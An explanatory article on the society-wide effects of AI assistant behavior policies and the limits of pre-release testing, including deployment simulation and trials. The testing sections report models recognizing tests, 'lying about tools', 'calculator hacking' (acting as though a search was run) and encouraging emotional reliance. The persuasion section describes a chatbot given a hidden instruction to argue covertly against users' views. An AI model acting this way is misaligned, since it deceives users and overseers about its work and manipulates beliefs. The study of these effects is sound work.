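# Societal effects of AI assistant behavior rules that testing before release cannot measure

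## What is an assistant's behavior policy, and when does its effect become societal?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its behavior policy is the set of rules and defaults its developer chooses for which requests it refuses, whether it takes sides in a political argument, how readily it corrects a mistaken user, how warm its replies sound, and other aspects of how it responds. Developers usually set out these rules and defaults in a published specification.

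Developers can check such a policy one conversation at a time. They write test questions, or they use a method called deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with an unreleased model to predict how often it will misbehave. But a policy that produces good answers in every one of those conversations may still change what people in a country believe, or how they argue, once many millions of them have used the same assistant for years. An aggregate effect is a change like this in a whole population, which nobody can detect by reading a single conversation.

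### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it since. The document describes how the company wants its models to behave, so it is partly a target. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes it to aim up to three months ahead of the models' current behavior. Training can lag behind the text or teach a model something the text rules out. The Spec also leaves out much of the finished product, including memory features, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. Any effect on society comes from what the assistant does in practice, and the written rules are only a guide to that behavior.

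OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) centers on a chain of command, in which every instruction has one of five levels of authority and a higher level overrides a lower one. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. Most are prohibitions, and they are why the assistant should refuse to help build a bomb. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Developer instructions come from firms that build their own products on OpenAI's models, and user instructions come from the person in the conversation. Guidelines have the lowest authority, and context alone can override them. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

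The policy has few hard rules, and much of the rest consists of defaults, which are what the assistant does when neither the user nor the developer has asked for anything else. OpenAI calls them "overridable starting points". Some, such as truthfulness and objectivity, are user-level defaults, which change only when someone explicitly asks. Others, such as tone and style, are guidelines, which may shift with the mood of the conversation. OpenAI writes defaults down mainly to make the assistant predictable. For instance, when a user wants to debate politics, neutrality can conflict with the free exploration of ideas, and a model without a default would resolve that conflict inconsistently.

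One default concerns moral commentary. When a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI's example of a good reply is a business plan, and its example of a violation is a reply that opens with ethical questions for the founder to consider. Either reply would do little harm in one conversation, and a user who disliked it could ask for the other in a sentence. But the default applies to everyone who doesn't ask, so OpenAI's choice determines whether a great many people receive moral commentary when they make a contested request.

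OpenAI reorganized the Spec on October 29, 2026, because more capable models run into situations that their instructions do not address and need good judgment there, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance is now organized around five values, which ask the models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI added defaults on supporting agency and following social norms. It also retired most of the detailed style guidance, so style should now adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains as a stronger default. The model can make a one-sided case if a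 user asks for it, but should not do so because it guesses that the user would like to hear one. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worked from a comparison of the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the new version similar in philosophy to the old one overall. He objects to one deletion, the removal of sections on loving humanity and being curious along with the style guidance, though neither is really a matter of style. The effect of removing style rules on a population is hard to predict. If replies adapt to each person, people's writing could grow more varied. If the model instead falls back on whatever manner it acquired in training, everyone gets that manner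 even though no written rule specifies it.

OpenAI comes closest to addressing aggregate effects in its red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged in the new version. In them, the company promises not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for "undermining human autonomy". This promise covers what people do with the models, but an aggregate effect can arise without anyone intending to manipulate, even from polite, accurate and well-meant answers.

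In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's new text also warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. In March 2026, the company had similarly described benefiting humanity as its own goal and one it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. This limit seems sensible, but it means that if anyone is to weigh a default's effects on society, it has to be the people who write the default, using whatever evidence they can get.

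### What could change in a population

In April 2024, a large group of researchers, mostly at Google, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), which they described as the first systematic treatment of the ethical and societal questions that such assistants raise. Much of the work was forecast. They expected people to use assistants as counsellors and companions and for help in choosing life goals, and thought this would eventually influence "who we want to be and to become". They also identified an "evaluation gap". Existing methods mostly examined the model by itself, so they could miss what happens when it interacts with users, other AI systems and institutions. The group saw possible benefits too, and suggested that cooperative assistants might find common ground that people had been unable to reach.

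The paper covers jobs, privacy, the environment and many other topics. Three possible effects concern what people believe, how they reason and how they talk to one another.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of opinions, ideas or expression across people. For example, ten friends might marry in the same summer, and each best man might ask an assistant for help with his toast. Each toast would be better than the speaker could have managed alone, but a guest at all ten weddings would hear the same kind of opening joke and the same turn to sincerity two minutes in. Variety is a property of the whole set of toasts, so an examiner who reads only one cannot tell that variety has fallen.

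Epistemic dependence means holding a belief, or being able to reason about something, only because of a source one cannot check. For example, a tenant asks an assistant whether the landlord may keep the deposit, gets a correct answer and repeats it with confidence. The tenant could not say what law the answer rests on and would not notice if the next answer were wrong. People have always depended on doctors and reference books in much the same way, which is usually sensible. Across a population, the worry is that everyone comes to rely on the same source and too few people keep the knowledge or practice needed to catch its mistakes.

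A discourse norm is a shared expectation about how people should speak, argue, disagree or apologize. Suppose the staff of an office get into the habit of having an assistant draft their apologies, and its drafts always acknowledge the fault, describe the trouble it caused and offer a remedy. After a year or two, the whole office may find a plain "sorry, my mistake" curt, even from a colleague who has never used an assistant and so has no conversations with one in which the effect could be seen.

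None of these is bad by definition. Opinion becomes less varied if more people accept that vaccines do not cause autism, but few would call that a loss.

### From one harmless answer to an aggregate effect

The simplest way for an assistant's behavior policy to affect society is through a shared lean, a tilt in the assistant's answers that reaches all its users and so does not average out. For example, if an assistant describes nuclear power slightly more favorably than the evidence warrants, each reader's opinion shifts too little for anyone to notice or mind, but a hundred million readers shift in the same direction, and no opposite error elsewhere cancels the effect.

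Small changes can also accumulate in one person. Suppose each conversation moves someone's opinion by d points, and a fraction f of the total shift survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the shift approaches d/(1 − f). With one conversation a week and d equal to 0.1 points, the shift levels off at 1 point if 90 percent survives from week to week. If 99 percent survives, the shift is about 4 points after a year and will eventually approach 10. A test of a single conversation measures only d, so it can't distinguish these cases, which differ in f. Measuring f takes time. Real opinions may not follow this formula, and a person who notices the assistant's slant may start to discount it.

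Users also repeat the assistant's way of framing a question in conversation, school essays and online reviews, and some of the people who hear or read it adopt it. Some of this text ends up on the web, where developers collect training data, so later models are trained on more examples of the framing than earlier ones were. Meanwhile, teachers, editors and employers adjust their idea of a normal essay or letter to match the ones they now receive. By this stage, correcting the policy of the assistant that introduced the framing would not remove it, because it no longer depends on that assistant.

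### The arithmetic of a shared lean

A short calculation shows how much the number of separate sources people consult matters. Suppose a population takes advice on a yes-or-no question from N advisers, each with an equal share of the listeners. Each adviser shifts its listeners toward yes or no by some number of percentage points, called its lean. Nobody knows the direction of an adviser's lean in advance, so the lean is treated as random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Let r be the correlation between any two advisers' leans, which is 0 if the leans are independent and 1 if they are identical.

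The average lean across the population is the sum of the N leans divided by N. Its variance contains N terms of size s², one for each adviser, and N(N − 1) terms of size rs², which come from the pairs, all over N²:

Variance of the average lean = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

Adding advisers shrinks the N term but does not change the r term. When s is 5 points, the square root of the formula gives the typical size of the tilt across the whole population.

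| Who gives the advice | Correlation r | Typical average lean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent advisers | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 slightly similar advisers | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 advisers with much in common | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Four equally used, independent assistants | 0 | 2.5 |
| Four equally used, similar assistants | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| One assistant | – | 5 |

In every row, each listener has one adviser whose lean is typically 5 points, so an inspector who examined the advisers one at a time could not tell the rows apart. The hundredfold difference between the top and bottom rows comes entirely from whether the advisers' errors cancel. The 5 points in the bottom row is only a typical lean, so a single assistant might, by luck or care, be almost neutral on the question, or it might be 10 points off, and the whole population would share the result.

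The top row can mislead because human advisers were never independent of one another. Doctors train from the same textbooks and columnists read each other. At a correlation of 0.25, ten thousand such advisers steady public opinion no better than four independent assistants would. How much assistants have worsened matters therefore depends on how alike human advice already was, which is hard to measure. Assistants are unlikely to be independent either, since their developers draw on overlapping text and similar training methods. If the correlation among assistants is 0.5, adding competitors cannot bring the typical lean below about 3.5 points, which is s times the square root of r.

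A behavior policy mainly affects s. OpenAI's objectivity default is meant to keep s small. If it reduced s from 5 points to 1, a single assistant would leave a typical lean of 1 point, which is less than four independent assistants would leave with s still at 5. Competition and variety among assistants affect N and r instead.

A few AI products now serve a large part of humanity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven. ChatGPT had passed 900 million in February 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from that December. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That count is monthly and rose by 350 million in a year, according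 to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two totals should not be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both products.

The effective number of advisers is even smaller when some assistants have more users than others. The sum of the squared user shares then replaces 1/N in the formula. Four independent assistants with 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the users leave a typical lean of 3.6 points, slightly more than two such assistants with half the users each would leave.

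## What can tests before release measure, and what do they leave out?

The simplest test of a behavior policy is a fixed set of prompts. An evaluator collects requests, runs the unreleased model on each one, and has people or another model grade the replies. To check a default on moral commentary, for example, a developer could send the model 2,000 requests for business plans and count the replies that open with ethical questions. The test costs little, and anyone can repeat it on the next model. It is also good for finding rare, severe failures, because the evaluator can pick prompts likely to provoke them.

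That selection makes the result a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, include a set of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave, called Challenging Prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared results on this set with what the models did after release. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content in 15.9 percent of its replies to the relevant prompts, but in 38 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary use. With GPT-5.2, the rate on the test prompts fell to less than a seventh of what it had been, while the rate in ordinary use roughly halved.

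Models can also often recognize a test. When given whole conversations to classify, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9 percent of those from standard test suites as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

### Studies that include the user

Some harms build up over many exchanges, but a test with a fixed prompt covers only one. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes a standard safety test, yet the student's decisions and emotional attachments gradually change. Fixed prompts also represent only one kind of user, although models adjust their answers to the person they seem to be talking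 to. Finally, these tests measure the model's output but not its effect, so a grader can label a reply manipulative without knowing whether it would change anyone's decision.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose interactive evaluation, which follows an exchange over several turns or sessions and measures what happens to the person as well as the model's answers. The evaluator picks a realistic use, states how the model's behavior might affect the user, and decides how to involve people. To test the default on moral commentary, researchers might randomly assign several hundred volunteers to spend a month with an assistant that comments or one that does not, then compare what each group believes, does and writes. They would also see whether volunteers who find the commentary tiresome argue with it or stop asking.

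Controlled studies like this can establish cause and effect, but they are expensive and somewhat artificial. Chat logs cover millions of real conversations, but researchers can't easily tell from them what caused a change, and outside researchers seldom get access. Evaluators can also have a model play the user. This is cheap and exposes nobody to harm, but simulated users can misrepresent some groups of people and understate the differences within them. Even without human participants, longer conversations reveal behavior that single prompts miss. In one earlier set of tests, some models expressed human-like desires only after a few turns.

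### Deployment simulation

Deployment simulation gives up the live user in exchange for realistic conversations in very large numbers. OpenAI published its method in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and keep everything before the cut.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
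3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for every listed misbehavior, and a grading model counts how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, they fixed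 their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a log scale, between forecast and actual rates of misbehavior across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases). The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because actual rates ranged from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, and a method could score well just by separating common misbehaviors from rare ones.

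A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). These were the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and Challenging Prompts offered a comparison. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

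The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some close hits and some bad misses:

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
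| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The audit in step 3 would have caught this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. But the forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate off by a factor of about three.

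The simulation was closer than that no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favors a no-change forecast. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories, but a developer can't be sure beforehand which categories those will be.

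Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly. If they are right, better engineering should reduce the errors considerably. OpenAI has kept using the method. In September 2026, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many serious flags as for the earlier model Sol.

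### What the simulation holds fixed

Replaying old conversations with a new model cannot show how users would respond to it, even if the simulation imitates the product perfectly. The users wrote their messages to an older model. If the new model is blunter, some of them would have argued with it, asked something else or stopped asking, but the simulation keeps their messages the same. It also ends after one reply, which no user reads. OpenAI lists users' adaptation to a new model as a source of error. Its team tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. This suggests that one turn is enough for counting these misbehaviors, but it is not evidence about how they affect readers.

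The list of misbehaviors also limits what the tests can measure. Each grader labels only the final reply, so a misbehavior has to be visible there. The category closest to dependence is emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation. Its actual rate was three times the forecast, and the forecast also got the direction of change wrong. Even an exact forecast would cover only replies that encourage dependence, and people can come to depend on an assistant that never encourages them to, because it is helpful and always available.

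Developers could extend the list, since OpenAI notes that the method can simulate any property of a model in use. A developer could write graders for political slant or moral commentary and run two versions of a policy on the same conversations, which would give a decent estimate of how an assistant leans on the questions people really ask. Developers could also measure variety by simulating, for example, ten thousand wedding toasts and comparing them with a program. The simulation would not show how many speakers rewrite their toasts, or whether guests come to expect that kind of speech.

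### The difference between two societies

Suppose a developer has to choose between policy A, under which the assistant volunteers an opinion on contested questions, and policy B, under which it does not. The quantity that would settle the societal question is the difference between a society that has used an assistant under policy A for years and the same society under policy B. For n people and a period of T years, it is

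τ(T) = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(everyone on A, T) − Yᵢ(everyone on B, T)]

where Yᵢ is the outcome for person i, for example 1 if that person supports nuclear power and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all n people. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, use this formula without the time period for experiments on social networks, and describe the two conditions as parallel universes. Its usual name is the global average treatment effect, according to *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025). For homogenization, an average is not enough, since two societies can have the same average opinion while one of them is far more uniform. There the developer would need to compute a measure of variety, such as the standard deviation of opinions, for each society and subtract.

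An ordinary randomized trial can sometimes stand in for the two universes. Ugander and colleagues give the example of a search engine that tests a new color scheme on some users. One user's colors hardly affect another user's behavior, so those who see the new scheme behave as they would if everyone saw it.

A test that gives some volunteers policy A and others policy B fails under interference, which means that one person's outcome depends on what other people receive. A volunteer on policy B still has lunch with colleagues on policy A, reads their emails and hears their opinions, so neither group is a sample from a society with a single policy.

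Research on social media has run into the same problem. In a typical trial, some users quit for one to three weeks while nearly all their friends stay on. But critics of social media are making a claim about the mass adoption of these platforms by teenagers over years, as Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. Mass adoption can affect even a teenager who has never joined, because friends pass on content, moods spread, people who aren't on the platform miss out socially, and schools and other institutions adapt. Felton concludes that small effects in such trials are weak evidence against the idea that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, though he does not conclude that it did. He says widespread access to generative AI also calls for trials on whole groups of people.

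### People and institutions adapt

A prediction can change the thing it predicts. A bank that judges an applicant likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and give a way to write the problem down. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the cases that arise once that model is in use. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a number for how badly the model does on case Z. Two averages are then easy to confuse:

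Loss in actual use = average of ℓ(Z; new model) over cases from D(new model)

Loss on past cases = average of ℓ(Z; new model) over cases from D(old model)

Deployment simulation estimates an average like the one on the second line, where the loss is the rate of a misbehavior. The two lines are nearly equal when people barely react to the change of model, and the good forecasts in OpenAI's study suggest that this is often true for the misbehaviors on its list over a few months. Effects on society consist of people's reactions, so a developer who wants to measure those effects also wants to know the difference between the two lines.

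Developers also retrain their models on newer data, which closes a loop. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, counts chatbots and AI assistants among the systems to which this applies. In the simplest version of his model, the outcome has a stable part s, which does not depend on the model, and a part that follows the current prediction x with strength β. Each round of retraining then gives

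next x = s + β × current x

If β lies between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at s/(1 − β), which is twice the stable part, s, when β is 0.5 and ten times it when β is 0.9. When β is negative, the loop dampens the prediction. For example, an app may predict that a road will be clear, and so many drivers then take it that it jams. Hardt proves that retraining still converges toward the stable part when β is above 1, as long as the developer adds a large enough penalty on extreme predictions.

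In this model, β is the change in x from the second round of retraining divided by the change from the first. But both rounds have to use data that people produced while a model was deployed, so β isn't available before the first release. If public opinion is also drifting for other reasons, this ratio no longer isolates β.

Institutions also adapt, and not always in the same way. Once most pupils write essays with an assistant, a school might move to oral exams, or it might accept assisted essays and expect more of them. Either practice could become hard to reverse once universities and employers relied on it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that releasing a capable AI system often leaves several stable outcomes possible, and that small details of timing, scale or design may determine which one a society reaches.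 They argue from theory and do not estimate how often this happens. When it does, data from before the release fit all the possible outcomes equally well.

By the time a three-year trial produced its result, hardly anyone would still be using the model it tested. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5 in August 2025 and was running GPT-5.4 by March 2026. The result would keep some value if the behavior policy had stayed the same across models, but developers revise their policies too.

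### How large would a trial have to be?

Suppose that researchers accept these limits and simply want to know whether policy A shifts opinion on a yes-or-no question. They assign n people to each policy, and about half of each group would answer yes. The difference between the two groups' shares then has a variance of 0.25/n + 0.25/n, or 0.5/n. By convention, a trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist (its significance level). For that, the true difference d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the square root of the variance:

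d = 2.80 × √(0.5/n), so n = 2.80² × 0.5/d² ≈ 3.92/d²

Detecting a shift of 1 percentage point (d = 0.01) takes 39,200 people per group, and detecting one of 0.1 points takes 3.92 million per group, or 7.84 million in all. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a 0.1-point shift would amount to 1.2 million people.

Trials of nearly this size exist. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment with AI-written product descriptions that covered 4,772,937 online shoppers. Split into two equal groups, that many people would be enough to detect a shift of about 0.13 points. But the experiment consisted of five one-week parts, and an online shop records purchases automatically, whereas researchers have to ask people for their opinions. At five dollars an interview, 7.84 million interviews would cost 39 million dollars. If researchers also interview everyone before the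 trial, and the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, they need about 36 percent as many participants, though each needs two interviews. A large AI company could afford these interviews.

Yet even this trial would miss most of the effect that policies have on people through other people. Suppose that using policy A raises a person's chance of answering yes by *a* percentage points. Suppose also that living in a society where everyone uses A adds another *b* points, and that this addition is proportional to the share of people who use it. If half the population is on each policy, the chance rises by *a* + *b*/2 in the A group and by *b*/2 in the B group. The trial measures the difference between the groups, which is *a* whatever the value of *b*. If the whole society adopts A, the chance rises by *a* + *b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, a trial of 7.84 million people would probably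 detect the 0.1-point difference, while adoption by the whole society would raise the chance by 1.1 points.

The number b can also be negative. A better cover letter may raise an applicant's chance of an interview by 5 points, but only by moving that applicant ahead of others. When everyone has the better letter, nobody gains, so a is 5, b is −5 and the total is zero. A trial of individuals would then exaggerate the effect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that spillovers generally push measured effects toward zero, so many near-zero results in social media trials may be artifacts. That is right when other people's use has an effect in the same direction as one's own, which seems likely for opinions, but the fact that b hasn't been measured is not evidence that it is large.

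*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports no spillovers in an experiment with a health chatbot that helped patients prepare for a visit to the doctor. The researchers found that doctors who had seen these patients did not begin to treat their other patients differently. In other settings, the product itself causes spillovers. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a video platform's recommender learns from all its users together, so a change for one group also alters what the other group sees and shrinks the measured difference. An assistant that learns from the feedback of both groups would have the same problem.

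One remedy is to assign whole communities instead of individuals. If a coin toss decides each person's policy, someone with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being on policy A along with all ten. Ugander and colleagues therefore divide a social network into clusters of people with many ties to one another and give each cluster a single policy. The price is a loss of precision, because people in the same place tend to resemble each other. If r is the correlation between the opinions of two people in the same town, and researchers interview m people in each, the number of towns per group is

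towns per group = (3.92/d²) × [r + (1 − r)/m]

The bracketed expression has the same form as the one for the shared lean, and adding interviews in each town again leaves the r term unchanged. Even if r is only 0.01, detecting a 1-point shift takes at least 392 towns per group, and detecting a 0.1-point shift takes at least 39,200.

A trial that assigns different policies to different towns can measure effects that spread between neighbors, but it misses the equilibrium effect, the effect once everyone has adopted the assistant and people and institutions have adjusted. The towns share national newspapers, universities and large employers, which would not change their habits just for the towns on one policy. They also share the web, where developers will gather the text for later models.

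### Too expensive, or impossible before wide use

Developers could measure much of what they now leave unmeasured if they had more money. They could estimate how much an assistant's replies to real questions lean in one direction and how much they vary. They could also recruit volunteers and measure how much a month of use changes them and how much of that change remains the following year. Detecting small effects would require larger trials, and detecting spillovers between neighbors would require trials on whole towns, but both are possible in principle. A five-year trial is also possible, although developers are unlikely to delay a release that long.

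Other quantities do not exist until many people use the assistant. Schools would not redesign their exams because 5,000 volunteers have an assistant, for example, so a trial of that size cannot show how schools will respond to wide use. Nor can it show how strong the retraining loop will be, or which outcome a society will settle into when several are possible. Researchers can try to predict these things with simulated societies. A developer can also widen access in stages and observe what happens, but that already means releasing the product to part of the public.

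Supporters of interactive evaluation can fairly object that developers have hardly begun the measurement that more funding could make possible. All 20 of OpenAI's categories describe the model's replies, and none requires measuring people. This work may also cost less than it seems. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once a study with people has linked a pattern in a model's replies to an effect on users, evaluators can search for that pattern with cheap fixed prompts. They also cite researchers who combined millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users to study emotional well-being. Medicine and the car industry have long studied how their products affect people, both during development and after release.

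Interactive studies could even measure some of the effects that pass between people. Researchers might have 500 office workers draft their apologies with an assistant for a month, then show those apologies to colleagues who have never used one and ask how curt a plain "sorry, my mistake" now seems. This would measure one step in the spread of a discourse norm without requiring mass adoption. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that controlled studies may still miss changes in institutions, professional practices and social arrangements. For example, researchers could estimate how readily office workers pick up longer apologies from each other and still not know whether employers would start to expect them from everyone.

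## Do assistants move opinions, and do they make them more alike?

Persuasion experiments usually measure whether an assistant changes the average opinion, while worries about homogenization concern whether it makes people's opinions more alike. An assistant could do either without the other, but commentators often treat evidence about one as evidence about the other.

### Average and spread

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In a population made up of groups, such as regions or parties, it splits into two parts:

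Total variance = Σ pᵢσᵢ² + Σ pᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the population, σᵢ² is the variance of opinion within the group, μᵢ is the group's average opinion, and μ is the average for everyone. The left sum is the variance within groups, and the right sum is the variance between them.

Suppose that two people in the countryside and two in the city rate a plan to charge cars for entering the city center, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favor). Four imaginary assistants would change their opinions as follows:

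| What the assistant does | Countryside | City | Average | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30, 50 | 50, 70 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Moves everyone 5 points toward the charge | 35, 55 | 55, 75 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Moves everyone halfway to 50 | 40, 50 | 50, 60 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Reinforces the typical view in each place | 25, 35 | 65, 75 | 50 | 25 | 400 | 425 |
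| Encourages dissent in each place | 25, 65 | 35, 75 | 50 | 400 | 25 | 425 |

The last two assistants both produce the opinions 25, 35, 65 and 75, so the total variance is the same. But when the assistant reinforces local views, neighbors nearly agree and the city and the countryside become opposing blocs. When it encourages dissent, neighbors disagree sharply and the two places hardly differ on average. A poll that did not record where people live would give the same results for both societies, so anyone who reports that people are becoming more alike has to say which people they compared.

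Studies also differ in what they measure. Some examine only the answers assistants give, others examine what people write with an assistant's help, and a few examine the beliefs people report. Only the last kind gives direct evidence about opinions, because readers may ignore a slanted answer, and students can hand in very similar essays while disagreeing as much as before.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

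The best evidence on beliefs comes from a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. The instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where the topic fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but during the final survey they had one conversation with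 a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The outcome was an index of three questions, each with a five-point answer scale. They asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult about $1,500 a month, and whether every citizen should have a guaranteed income that is enough to live on. Positive numbers mean movement toward the side the assistant argued, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals:

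| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Same shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| $1,500 payment as a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The figures in the last row count a neutral answer as a vote against the payment. For covert argument, the standard error is 1.36 points, so by the usual rule for statistical power, an experiment like this would reliably detect only shifts of about 3.8 points or more. The experiment rules out a large covert effect on the vote, but it can't distinguish a 1-point shift from no shift or from a 3-point shift.

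The covert assistant had few chances to argue, raising basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had come across the topic, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to the platform for all three groups. Even then, 40 percent of the covert group never encountered it. Among people who received the argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert assistant wrote a median of 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

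Timing may explain part of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations for people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the final 24 hours, and 0.059 for those with an opening in the final seven days. The effect seems to fade, but people chose their own conversations, so the groups may differ in other ways. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted.

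Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up. But people assigned to hear arguments for basic income averaged only 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those assigned to hear arguments against it averaged 1.8. Those are too few conversations to tell what would happen to someone who encountered the same slant every day.

### From a hidden instruction to an unintended lean

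The assistant in this experiment argued against whatever each person already believed. The 1 and 21 points therefore measure movement toward the opposite side, and a group's average opinion could stay the same even as both sides moved. In the covert group, opponents of basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations toward it and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. Given the sizes of the two camps, the average moved by less than 0.01, while the camps came about 0.08 closer together. In the open conversation, supporters moved 0.42 toward the other side and opponents moved 0.22. If the camps had the same relative sizes in the open group, average support fell by about 0.19 and the distance between the camps shrank by 0.64. These are rough calculations from subgroup estimates, but they suggest that an assistant that challenges everyone mainly brings opinions closer together.

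An unintended lean would instead push both camps in the same direction. The experiment could not detect a lean already in the assistant, because all three groups used the same underlying models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. If those models already favored basic income, for example, that lean would have reached all three groups and would not show up as a difference between them. Like other trials of individuals, this one also leaves out most of the influence users have on one another.

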